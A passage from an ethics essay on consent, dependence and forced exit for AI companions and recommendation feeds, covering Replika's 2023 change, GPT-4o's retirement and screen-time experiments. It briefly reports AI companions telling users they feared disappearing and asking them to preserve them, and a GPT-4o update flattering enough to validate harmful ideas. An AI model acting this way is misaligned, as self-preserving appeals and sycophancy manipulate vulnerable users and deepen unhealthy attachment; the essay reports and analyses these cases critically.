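In *Heroin Addiction and Voluntary Choice*, Edmund Henden (2013) argues that both sides focus too much on the strength of the craving. He thinks a choice is involuntary if the person makes it because she believes she has no acceptable alternative. Someone who cannot resist a wonderful job offer still accepts it voluntarily, but someone who gives her wallet to a robber acts involuntarily, even if the robbery turns out to be a prank. Many people in heroin trials have failed at treatment several times and are severely depressed. They may find life on the street unbearable and believe, perhaps wrongly, that they could never abstain. If they join the trial because nothing else seems possible, their consent may not be voluntary,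 although they could have resisted the drug.

Henden's test is stricter than Miller and Wertheimer's test for offers, which would count the trial as a new option that doesn't undermine consent. Henden would probably also have more doubts than they would about the lonely man's consent. But a stricter test could exclude people who have the most to gain. Uusitalo and Broers (2015), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Research on Heroin-Assisted Treatment*, argue that an account of voluntariness must be one that people can meet in their actual situations.

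The most recent reply, *An ethical defense of safer supply* (Krieger, 2026), argues that addiction makes it harder to choose between using a drug and not using it, but not much harder to choose between two sources. A person who will use heroin either way isn't compelled to prefer the clinic's supply to the street's, and she has the same reasons as anyone else to want the safer one. Addiction can distort the choice of source if one supply is available sooner, so clinics should take care over timing. They should also ask for consent when the person is neither severely intoxicated nor in severe withdrawal.

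This distinction works well for heroin patients. It also raises no problem for the lonely man's first agreement, because he had never used a companion and did not crave one. It helps less a year later, when asking him whether he wants to continue makes him choose between using and not using, the choice that addiction impairs. He might do better choosing between his present companion and a less effusive one, unless he craves the effusiveness. Henden's argument suggests that if the man stays because he believes his brother no longer wants to hear from him, it could also help to phone his brother before he decides.

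The comparison with heroin has limits. During the Kirk trials, participants used the "Report Harm" button only for technical problems, and nothing in the results suggests that most of the 23 percent could not have stopped. A mild increase in wanting is a reason to ask people like them again with some care, but not to presume that they cannot answer.

### What a provider could tell a user at the start

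Before the Kirk trials, a provider could have truthfully said that nobody knew what a month with a relationship-seeking AI would do. Now it could say that people tend to find the AI less engaging as the novelty fades, and that about a quarter end up liking it less but feeling sadder to stop using it. It could add that about a fifth do so even with a much colder AI, and that a month of conversations did not improve mental health, although some companions have relieved loneliness over shorter periods. Pettigrew would want the user to have this kind of evidence from other people, though the user still couldn't know from it whether he will be in that quarter.

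A notice that the companion is software would add little because, as Luria said, nearly all users already know. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier judged likely to come from teenagers. They found guilt, grief and distress even in users who knew the companion was software. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so they cannot say how common these feelings are.

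The provider could also describe warning signs. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, distinguish relying on a companion for comfort from reliance that becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's judgment. They read 114 conversations donated by users of Character.AI and Replika, and found at least one behavior related to overreliance in 63 percent of them but visible harm in about 10 percent. A warning at the first sign would alarm many users who show no visible harm. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to patterns that recur and build on each other.

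Letting users set how warm the AI is would probably help more. Several providers already offer a choice of tone, but they present it as a matter of taste, when the Kirk trials show that it also affects how attached people become. Warmth is most appealing on the first day, and participants came to like the colder versions better, so the default could be a fairly reserved companion. Users could turn up the warmth later if they still wanted it.

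### Asking again after a month or a year

Zhao and Lin wanted researchers to renew consent with people who have brain implants, and a provider could do the same with users after a month. By then, much of the novelty has gone and the user knows things about the arrangement that no notice could have taught him. But a month with a relationship-seeking AI also makes people want AI companionship more, so some users would agree to continue because of the month they were supposed to be evaluating.

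It would help to ask about liking and wanting separately. If the lonely man enjoys the companion more than he did at first and would miss it, there is little reason to worry. But if he would miss it badly and no longer enjoys it much, someone should talk to him before treating his answer as final.

Krieger's advice about timing applies fairly well here. The provider should not ask during an affectionate conversation, or on the user's first evening without the companion. The experiment Kraut and Yang describe suggests that many people could manage two weeks off before they answer. But its participants had volunteered, and most were giving up a work tool. A compulsory break could be dangerous for someone who talks to a companion because he is suicidal, so providers should make breaks optional.

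Asking users for consent more than once can help even if no single answer is reliable. *The voluntary nature of decision making in addiction* rejects the idea that people with addictions are either fully autonomous or not autonomous. If the voluntariness of a choice can vary over time, asking again gives a user who agreed on a bad day another chance to decide. But if the provider asked every week, he would soon be tapping "I agree" without reading. A serious conversation after the first month, and another each year, would probably achieve more than weekly pop-ups.

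Renewing consent can also let someone continue past an agreed end date. The first participants in NAOMI, a Canadian heroin trial, had agreed to leave after a year. As that date approached, *Policy makers ignoring science and scientists ignoring policy* suggested re-examining their consent, because other studies had shown that the treatment worked and the participants could not get it outside research. Someone who agrees to a companion for six months could likewise find that it has done him good. He should be able to revise the end date as well as the decision to start.

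### Reliance that the user would endorse

Under AI developers' published guidelines, a user's reliance on an AI should be something the user would endorse on reflection. A man who has an AI write his letters to the tax office probably doesn't want to learn to write them himself, so his reliance is fine. The lonely man might endorse having the companion plan his meals but, on reflection, be dismayed that he speaks to nobody else on Sundays.

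Reflective endorsement is a better aim than keeping people in conversation, and it leaves room for users who want different things. Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their own values, and that even a well-meaning AI disempowers them if it substitutes its judgment for theirs. Aiming for reflective endorsement at least makes the user's judgment decisive. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* asks designers to balance immediate well-being with long-term autonomy, but someone still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and the user seems the right person to do so.

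Nobody can observe what a user would endorse on reflection, so the AI has to guess during the conversation, and the developers mostly train it on what people approve of at the time. A developer that took its own standard seriously would give more weight to ratings collected weeks later, ideally from people who had taken a break. It could also use these ratings to compare levels of warmth, and choose the one that former users were most glad to have had.

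Later ratings would identify the man who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote, but not the people in Anthropic's study who had come to believe something false and were still pleased about it. Reflection only counts if it is informed, and these users wrongly thought they were informed. Someone else therefore has to check the facts, whatever the user thinks of the conversation. Later approval is also circular, as in the translator example, because the companion may have shaped the preferences the user relies on when reflecting.

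A partial remedy is for the lonely man to do some of the reflection in advance. In his first week, he could write down what would worry him, such as no longer calling his brother. A year later, someone other than the companion could show him the note. Unlike a self-binding directive, the note would not commit him to anything, and he might reply that his brother had become unbearable. But he would be responding to his own concern, written down before the companion had much chance to influence it.

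A developer that correctly guessed what its users would endorse would still not have their consent. If a patient is awake and able to answer, a surgeon must ask her before operating, even if she would say yes. Reflective endorsement is useful for deciding how a companion should behave between the times someone asks the user what he wants. A provider that is confident the lonely man would endorse his reliance on it can have someone ask him, and stop if he says no.

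## When the provider changes or ends the companion

A provider can end a companion service while the user still consents to it. This is a forced exit, in which the provider or the state ends an arrangement against the person's wishes. The provider can also keep the app running but change the companion so much that the user hardly recognizes it the next time he opens the app.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 cases in which a provider changed or ended a companion, on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Safety or regulation was among the reasons in 15 cases, and money or company circumstances in 11. Researchers have studied the Replika and GPT-4o cases most closely.

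### Replika in February 2023

Replika had about 2.5 million active users, and roughly half its users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Subscribers, who paid $19.99 a month, could engage in erotic roleplay. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data because of reports that minors could access sexual content. The authority gave the company, Luka, 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue.

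Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for all users worldwide without alerting them. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reaction on Reddit was so strong that moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, Luka let people who had signed up before February 1 go back to their earlier companions.

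De Freitas and colleagues analyzed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141 after the change, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts stayed high for nearly a month, and no similar rise occurred in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update that June. This is good evidence that the change caused the distress, but not of how many of the 2.5 million users felt it, since contented users had less reason to post.

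In a separate survey, 120 users imagined that their Replika no longer existed. They expected to mourn it more than a favorite app, car or brand, but less than a pet (64 versus 75 on a 100-point scale). Replika's chief executive helped recruit them through the app's official forums, so they were probably more devoted than most users.

People can mourn a companion that still answers. Research on personal identity, which De Freitas and colleagues draw on, finds that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by moral character and personality than by memories. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) suggests that users recognize a particular AI by how it looks and sounds, how it usually behaves, and what it has been to them, and that some of these matter more to them than others. Nobody has directly tested this theory, but it would explain why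 removing one feature felt like replacing the companion, at least to people for whom being wanted was the main part of the relationship.

### GPT-4o, from August 2025 to its retirement

GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, and for 451 days it was the default in ChatGPT. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that there was no deprecation period. Ordinary accounts lost the older models as soon as they got GPT-5, and old chats opened in the new model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, relented within about a day. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for all paying users by August 12, but not for free users. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again. He also admitted that withdrawing the older models so abruptly was "a mistake", according to *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT*.

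On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. The company's reasons were that newer models now had the warmth and customization people had asked for, that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people use. The 0.1 percent figure may include free users in its total, though they couldn't choose GPT-4o. Even 0.1 percent is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

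OpenAI did not give safety as a reason in January. But Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that the company had earlier presented GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o at avoiding "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance".

Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, and 13 percent expressed dependence on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Posts that complained about losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention rights (28 percent compared with 15), but not clearly more likely to express grief. So part of the anger was about how OpenAI had made the change, and the company could have avoided that part even if it had to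 retire the model.

Wu followed the protest until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from only 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each. Of the posts that contained a demand, 46 percent were calls for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, 42 percent were calls for access to GPT-4o, and about 1 percent were calls for compensation or similar redress. These shares are approximate because the posts were sorted by GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, and Wu has so far checked only part of its work.

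### Lange's argument about who controls the relationship

The philosopher Benjamin Lange thinks that debates about AI companions focus too much on what the AI is like and too little on who controls it. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026), he sets out three conditions that people take for granted when they trust, confide in or forgive a friend.

Independence in a friendship means that what each friend contributes comes from her and not from an outsider's specifications. A person's kindness is her own, even though her upbringing shaped it. A companion can improvise, but its kindness depends on the provider, which sets its tone and limits and can change them later.

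Non-control means that nobody outside the friendship can decide at will how either friend behaves in it. Lange draws a comparison with parents who hire a nanny. They can tell her to be stricter about bedtime, but if they dislike her temperament, they have to find another nanny. Luka, by contrast, changed its companions' temperament with an update.

Non-substitutability means that no outsider can replace one of the friends while the friendship officially continues. A patient whose doctor retires begins a new relationship with the doctor's successor. But after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, existing conversations continued with newer models, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In Lange's terms, the record was continuous even though the participant had changed.

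Because companions fail all three conditions, the provider has what Lange calls unilateral relationship revision power. The provider can change how the companion behaves, and the user can't hold the provider to account within the relationship. Someone whose friend turns cold can ask her why, but when a Replika user asked his companion the same question, it couldn't answer for a decision that Luka had made. Luka used the same power even when it restored the old companions.

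Lange objects to combining the provider's power over the companion with a design that leads people to expect commitment, through persistent memory, a named persona and intimacy that deepens in stages. The power alone is not the problem, since novelists have it over their characters. Lange imagines a financial firm that scripts its advisors to win clients' trust, profits from that trust, and keeps the right to reassign the advisor or rewrite the script. Such a design is pro tanto wrong, meaning there is a weighty reason against it that other reasons can outweigh. The argument applies in a weaker form to ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not design for companionship but knew people were using that way.

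For Lange, a provider wrongs its users as soon as it invites expectations that the structure can't support, even if it never makes a harmful update or closes its service. That is hard to believe when a user talks happily to the same companion for thirty years. It seems more plausible that the provider takes on an obligation when it invites him to rely on the companion, and wrongs him only if it fails to meet that obligation.

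### The reply that users know it is a product

Replika's subscribers know that a company makes it, and the terms of service for such products usually let the company change or withdraw features. A user who accepted those terms can hardly complain that he wasn't told. Lange answers that the terms govern the sale, while the user's expectations come from the conversations. An advisor who has spent months drawing out a client's fears and ambitions can't cancel what she owes him by pointing to a disclaimer. Knowing that the companion is software doesn't prevent these expectations either, because the design affects users even when they know this.

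This answer is only partly convincing. Lange says the expectations are warranted, but a user can feel that his companion will always be there while knowing that it might not be. That feeling alone doesn't entitle him to permanence, though it may entitle him to something less, such as decent warning, since the company encouraged him to rely on the companion and earned money when he did. Users' knowledge that a companion might end therefore counts against a demand that OpenAI keep GPT-4o forever, but it is a poor defense of removing the model overnight. After August 2025 users also had Altman's promise of "plenty of notice" to rely on, which 15 days barely meets.

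The terms can also favor the company. Lange mentions that Character.AI's terms give the company perpetual and irrevocable rights over what users write, even after they delete their accounts, so it keeps a user's messages when he loses the companion.

### Changes that protect users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that it validated harmful ideas. The company reversed the update within days. OpenAI used the power that Lange objects to both when it released the update and when it reversed it, and users were better off because it could reverse it. Lange notes that a companion running on the user's own computer, under his control, would avoid the problem. But if such a companion began encouraging him to starve himself, nobody else could correct it.

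Lange can accept protective changes, because other reasons may outweigh the reason against them. It is harder to say how much change a protective reason justifies. The Italian authority was concerned about minors, and age checks addressed that concern. It is less clear why adults in Canada had to lose a feature they had paid for. The order took effect immediately, so Luka had no time to warn Italian users, but the company could have told users elsewhere what was happening and how long it might last.

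Sometimes a change is meant to reduce the danger of users' attachment to the companion. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. The warning may be right, but companies should be careful about using it to dismiss objections. A company could treat objections from a few users as a sign that hardly anyone cares, and objections from many as a sign that users are too attached to judge. It would be making the same mistake as a psychiatrist who took every refusal of treatment as proof that the patient lacked the capacity to decide.

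Some users came to prefer the change. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 43 people in close relationships with chatbots, and one was pleased that their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

### What the user agreed to

A company doesn't usually need its customers' consent to stop serving them. A provider that closes its service is no longer doing anything to the user, whereas removing Rita Leggett's implant required surgery on her. The complaint about a forced exit is therefore mostly about reliance. Because users had come to depend on the service, the provider may have been free to end it but not in the way it did.

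Replacing the companion raises more of a consent problem than ending it, because the provider keeps influencing the user every day through a companion he didn't choose. Suppose the lonely man agreed to a fairly reserved companion, and an update makes it effusive. Judging by the Kirk trials, the change could affect how attached he becomes. His agreement to the first companion doesn't obviously cover the second, even if it has the same name and remembers his brother.

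He might have agreed to changes in general, and that broad consent could be valid if the provider tells him about changes that matter and he can leave without losing everything. But he can't have agreed to a particular successor that didn't exist when he signed up, so the provider should introduce it and ask whether he wants to continue. Asking after every bug fix would be pointless, but a change in how warm, intimate or compliant the companion is seems important enough to ask about.

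### Notice and a transition period

Notice is the easiest remedy to provide, and some evidence suggests that it helps. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, people who were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended felt less loss than people whose interaction ended suddenly. The benefit was greatest for the most attached people. Losing a companion after a year is a much bigger loss, so the experiment doesn't show how many weeks of notice are enough.

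OpenAI gave some business customers more time, keeping GPT-4o in their customized versions of ChatGPT until April 3, 2026, 64 days after the announcement. Enterprise and education customers can also turn on certain older models for a limited period while they adapt, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Companies need time to rebuild workflows, and people who talked to the model at night also need time to work out whom to talk to instead.

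Do and colleagues also compared about seven million Reddit posts and comments from before and after 19 of their events. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings rose when the changes took effect. Several of these responses were worse when the change cut off more of the relationship, and when the provider offered little help with the transition, such as data export or continued access to the old version. The comparison probably overstates the average harm, because the researchers included changes that fell short of a complete loss of access only if they had provoked a documented backlash. It also covers only the two weeks after each change. The finding about transition help is still useful, because providers can offer that help even when they can't avoid the change.

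### Exporting memories and keeping old models

An export would let users take their conversations and the companion's instructions to another service. Some of the people Lee and colleagues studied already did this by hand. They kept documents about the companion's character and their history together, and used them to recreate the companion elsewhere. Providers could make this much easier, which would also help people who choose to leave but don't want to lose that history.

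Export works less well for anyone who thinks the companion is inseparable from the model. Rui's user could have moved every conversation to another service and still not have had Rui. Ru cites a short experiment in which an AI moved between bodies, and its memory of earlier interactions was not enough to persuade people that it was the same AI. Export also reduces privacy, because another company receives the user's most intimate conversations.

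Only access to the old model would satisfy such users. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available through its API, the interface that programmers use, but Wu reports that on February 17, 2026, it removed the API version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT. The most recent remaining fixed version dated from November 2024, so it lacked the later changes that ChatGPT users were used to.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests insurance to keep the companion's infrastructure running, or contracts that require a provider to release its code when it shuts down. These would help most when a company goes bankrupt. If the provider is withdrawing a model because it harms people, releasing it would leave no one able to correct it. In most other cases, a fixed period of continued access with safety fixes is a reasonable compromise.

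### How these remedies can deepen attachment

Some of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed said that their companion had asked them to create memory documents or had said it was afraid of disappearing. Such expressions of vulnerability often strengthened the bond. The documents also needed regular pruning, sometimes with the companion's help. A user who started keeping records in case the provider changed or ended the companion could end up spending his evenings maintaining them, and would then have more to lose if that happened.

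Lange points out that such behavior may look like unhealthy dependence when it is a rational response to a provider that could change the companion at any time. It could easily be both, since a man who checks every morning that his companion hasn't changed has good reason to worry, but the checking may still make it harder for him to think about anything else.

Restoring access can have a similar effect. When Altman brought GPT-4o back, he wrote in a post that Willison reproduced that OpenAI would watch usage while deciding how long to offer older models. This gave anyone who wanted to save the model a reason to use it more. Nobody seems to have measured whether people did, but a provider worried about emotional reliance should not make a companion's survival depend on how much people talk to it.

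It would be better for the company to promise the lonely man a minimum, such as six months' notice of any closure, than to guarantee that the companion will never change or end. The guarantee would remove his fear of losing it, but also one reason for him to keep up with other people. The company should also produce the export automatically, in a file he can read without the companion's help. The company, not the companion, should give him the notice. The companion should answer his questions truthfully and not ask him to save it. He could then spend some of the six months getting back in touch with his brother.

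## Social media feeds: wanting to stop and staying because others do

A social media recommendation feed is a stream of posts or videos that an algorithm picks for each user, largely from what that user has watched or skipped. It is an AI-managed arrangement, although people seldom think of it as something they entered. Few people would ask for six months' notice before a feed closed, and some would be glad if it did. Deleting the account takes a few minutes, yet many people use feeds more than they say they want to. Economists have been able to measure this gap because phones can record how long people spend on them.

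### Paying people to use their phones less

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song followed about 2,000 American adults for twelve weeks in 2020. An app on each person's phone recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The economists define addiction as the combination of habit formation, where using an app today makes people want it more tomorrow, and a self-control problem, where people use it more than they would have chosen in advance. Either can occur alone. A keen runner has a habit but no wish to run less, and someone can eat too much cake at a wedding without wanting more the next day.

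To measure habit, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes less a day than the control group in the first three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the next three. The most likely explanation is that the habit had weakened.

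To measure self-control, researchers gave a random 60 percent of participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so nobody could raise one for the same evening. Some versions let people get extra minutes after a wait. Participants weren't paid to use the tool, and those who already used their phones as much as they planned to would have had no reason to use it. But 78 percent set limits low enough to stop them and kept them into the final weeks, and use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, people gave up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. The tool works like a very mild version of the teacher's self-binding directive, one that she can cancel overnight.

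The economists combined these results in a model. Each person has a stock of habit, which changes according to a simple rule:

next stock = ρ × (current stock + current use)

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher ρ means that habits fade more slowly. A larger stock makes further use more attractive. In the moment, the person also acts as if each minute were worth slightly more than she assumed when planning. The researchers estimated the habit partly from how quickly the effect of the payments faded, and the temptation partly from the effect of the limits, which let people stick to their earlier plans.

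Habit increases the time people lose to temptation. Removing the temptation cuts use by 22 minutes a day at first, but using the apps less also weakens the desire to use them later, which cuts use further. In the model, the long-run reduction is 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of use. This is roughly the total if each minute saved leads to just over half a minute of further savings (22 + 12 + 6 + 3 and so on). The 31 percent is a share of time, so it does not mean that 31 percent of users are addicted.

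Several things make the estimate uncertain. The experiment ran in the first months of the pandemic, when people used their phones more. Participants had responded to an advertisement that fewer than 1% of viewers clicked on. The surveys also helped them set limits that matched their own ideal, and Allcott and colleagues suspect that a tool without this help would have had a smaller effect. On the other hand, the researchers excluded people who already used an app to limit their phone use, who probably had some of the strongest reasons to want one. TikTok was not among the apps studied.

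A more basic objection is that people may accept a commitment tool to please the researchers, or without thinking much about it. Allcott and colleagues cite work by Carrera and others showing that this happens with one-time offers of unfamiliar contracts. They reply that their own participants kept limits for twelve weeks, and that a different measure, based on how highly people valued the payments, suggested even larger self-control problems. The economists' later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), draws on the same experiment, so it is not a replication.

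### Knowing about a habit without acting on it

The participants who would receive payments found out three weeks ahead. Someone who took her own habit seriously would have started cutting down at once to make the paid weeks easier. Participants cut down by at most a small amount, about 12 percent of what the model predicts for a person who fully plans ahead. Yet they knew the apps were habit-forming. When the researchers asked them to predict their use after the payments ended, they got the lasting effect about right.

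This weakens the case that disclosure can make consent to a feed valid, because these people already knew what a warning that the app is habit-forming would have said. They were slightly less accurate about their self-control. Members of the control group underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, even though the survey had just reminded them of their recent use.

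Calling the extra time a self-control problem assumes that the plan is what the person really wants and that departing from it is a mistake, as the translator's earlier self would if she alone decided. A woman who planned to read but watched videos instead may have found that she preferred the videos. But the limit group provides better evidence of what people endorse on reflection than most providers collect. Its members had plenty of evenings in which to discover such a preference, and most kept their limits. They also reported less mindless use and said that their screen time was closer to their ideal.

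The benefits were modest. People who received the payments reported better concentration, but no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. They seem to have wanted some of their time back rather than relief from serious harm.

### Staying because others stay

A time limit is little use to someone who, like the men in the Thursday card game, stays because her friends do. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this problem among American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. They asked how much money a student would need to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on, and then how much she would need if the other students at her university deactivated theirs too. Some answers could have real consequences, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

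Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) reported in their working paper that the average TikTok user would have to be paid $59 to leave while others stayed, but would pay $28 to have everyone leave, herself included. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. The table shows how much better or worse off the average user would be in each alternative than in the present situation, which is set at zero.

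| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves and the others stay | −$59 | −$47 |
| Everyone stays | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone leaves | +$28 | +$10 |

If an economist asked each of 100 average TikTok users in a dormitory how much she would have to be paid to leave the app for four weeks while the others stayed, the economist would conclude that TikTok was worth $5,900 to the group. Yet together the same students would pay $2,800 for all of them to be off it. Both answers can be sincere because they compare TikTok with different things. A student deciding alone compares having TikTok with missing the jokes and party invitations that everyone else gets. Missing them leaves her $87 worse off than she would be on a campus without TikTok, and having an account recovers only $59 of that loss.

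The $59 figure may be too high, because people usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. But the trap requires only that a student would need payment to leave alone and would still prefer that everyone left. A more serious doubt is whether students believed that researchers could get a whole campus off TikTok. Someone might also welcome four weeks without TikTok during exams without wanting it to disappear for good. The results may not apply to a retired man whose friends have never used it.

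The student's consent is probably still valid. By Miller and Wertheimer's test, offering an account to someone whose friends already have one gives her another option. TikTok's popularity took away the option she would have liked best, but no single person did this, and her friends only did what she did. So TikTok may not wrong her by showing her videos, but her staying isn't evidence that she is better off because TikTok exists.

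An exit right would not help her much, because she can already leave. Even with no fees or hidden menus, she would be $59 worse off if she left alone, so a $40 reward for leaving would not persuade her. She needs other people to leave at the same time. Ten friends could sign a pledge to leave that takes effect only once eight of them have signed. The university could also make it easier for her to leave alone by requiring clubs to announce their events by email.

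A ban would solve the problem for the average student, but some students like TikTok and want it to exist, and a ban would force them to leave. Measures that reduce everyone's use a little are easier to justify, particularly because the two problems in this section probably reinforce each other. For example, someone who stays up too late posting gives her friends a reason to stay up too. Allcott and colleagues point out that if one person's use increases other people's, self-control problems have a larger effect on the whole population than they do in their model.

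### The features that regulators call addictive

Endless scroll loads new posts before the user reaches the bottom, so the feed has no natural stopping point. Autoplay starts the next video unless she intervenes. With both features, she has to decide to stop rather than decide to continue. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the European Commission, in its case against TikTok, argued that constantly rewarding users with new content can put them into "autopilot mode". The reports of mindless use in the Allcott experiment fit that description.

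Variable reward means that the user can't predict which swipe will bring something good. B. F. Skinner's experiments with pigeons showed that animals keep responding for a long time when rewards come unpredictably, and slot machines rely on the same effect. A feed's rewards are unpredictable even if nobody designs them to be, because some videos are always better than others. Like counts add another unpredictable reward, for the person who posts. Notifications instead bring back people who have already stopped.

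The Allcott experiment can't show how much each feature matters, because it changed the cost of using whole apps and left their design alone. Participants also found web browsers especially tempting, which suggests that the features are not the whole explanation. A browser mostly shows people what they look for, although they can open Facebook in one. An experiment that switched off one feature at a time would provide better evidence for a rule against that feature.

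Snapchat's streaks combine design with social pressure. A streak counts the consecutive days on which two friends have sent each other pictures, and it ends for both if either misses a day. Plaintiffs in Los Angeles named streaks and endless scrolling in their complaint, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*. A teenager who skips a day lets down a real friend, so her guilt is more reasonable than that of a user who leaves an AI companion idle, though Snap invented the streak she feels guilty about breaking.

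### Verdicts, settlements and preliminary findings

In the first of the Los Angeles trials, in March 2026, a jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent in designing and running Instagram and YouTube, and that they should have warned that the products could harm young users. The 20-year-old plaintiff received $6 million (Claims Journal, *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims*, 2026). The jury assigned 70 percent of the harm to Meta (The Next Web, *Meta settles bellwether Kentucky case, ending first school-district trial*).

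Meta argued that the plaintiff had been addicted to other people's posts, not to the platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Section 230 is the American law that largely protects platforms from liability for their users' content. The argument has some force, since a feed of dull videos would not be addictive. But Meta chose to use endless scroll and autoplay, which work the same way whatever the videos show. The judge let the verdict stand, and Meta appealed in July.

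The verdict is a test of how thousands of similar pending lawsuits might fare. Results since then have been mixed. Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy not destiny* reports that a second plaintiff, who had settled with the other companies, dropped his claims against Meta without receiving any money from it. In the next case, brought by two teenagers, TikTok, YouTube and Meta settled, and Snap was finalizing a settlement in early November, partway through jury selection. Settlements avoid a verdict, so they reveal little about whether the claims were right.

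The largest agreement is between Meta and a coalition of 51 attorneys general, who announced it on August 26, eight days into a trial. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes the terms, which still needed a court's approval. Meta would pay up to $17 billion over ten years. Users under 18 would get two hours a day by default and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either restriction. Meta would also hide like counts from them, block notifications at night and during school, and offer a feed that doesn't use personal data to choose what they see.

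If other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit drops to one hour and the nightly block runs from ten until seven. This condition makes sense if platforms face a version of the students' problem, since a company that restricts teenagers on its own may send them to a competitor. Meta has urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt similar measures, according to Daily Journal's *Meta reaches $17B settlement over youth mental health harms*. A shared limit also helps teenagers, because they don't miss late-night conversations if their friends are blocked too. But if many parents lift the block, the children of those who don't will be left out again.

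The European Commission has gone further, with cases that also cover adults. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalized recommender system. The Commission thought TikTok had not properly assessed how these could harm its users, including minors and vulnerable adults. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". It could be fined up to 6 percent of its parent company's worldwide turnover.

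In July the Commission made similar accusations against Facebook and Instagram and demanded that Meta disable features such as infinite scroll (Associated Press, *Facebook and Instagram ordered to dismantle design features EU calls addictive*, 2026). In November it found that TikTok's recommendation algorithm risks exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content, which TikTok also denies (Ruffino, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them before the Commission decides.

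The American cases mostly concern people who were children when they began, so a court can hold a company liable without deciding whether an adult's agreement would have been valid. For adults, a default limit that they could lift would respect their choices better than a ban. Senator Josh Hawley proposed such a limit in 2019, set at 30 minutes a day, but his bill would also have prohibited infinite scroll and autoplay. The Allcott experiment suggests that many adults would welcome a limit if someone helped them choose it. Thirty minutes is far below what most participants used, so many people would probably soon switch off Hawley's default.

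### How far the comparison with companions goes

Like a feed, an AI companion adapts to its user, and its provider may earn more the longer the user stays. Someone who keeps scrolling after the videos stop being fun resembles the people in the Kirk trials who came to like the AI less but want it more. The lonely man's companion could use notifications as easily as TikTok does, and in place of endless scroll it can always ask him another question.

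Meta's defense would be harder for a companion's provider to use. Other people make most of what appears in a feed, but the provider's own model generates the companion's messages to the lonely man. The provider can hardly blame a third party if one of those messages reads "I can't live without you."

Leaving on your own is also easier with a companion than with a feed in one respect, because the lonely man's friends won't exclude him if he stops talking to it. An exit right would therefore do more for him than for the student. But if the companion also runs the card game, he is in the same position as the student and has his attachment to deal with as well.

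The most important difference is that many feed users still want to use the feed less. Researchers can compare their behavior with that wish, and the limit tool can enforce it. The lonely man may have no such wish. Given the same tool, he might set no limit, and his screen time would then match his stated ideal. A provider could present that match as proof that he has no problem, but it would be fairer to compare his screen time with his note from the first week.

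## Laws that guarantee a way out

Lawmakers who wanted to give the lonely man a right to leave could start from the rules on subscriptions, where people usually want to get out of a monthly charge.

### Canceling a subscription

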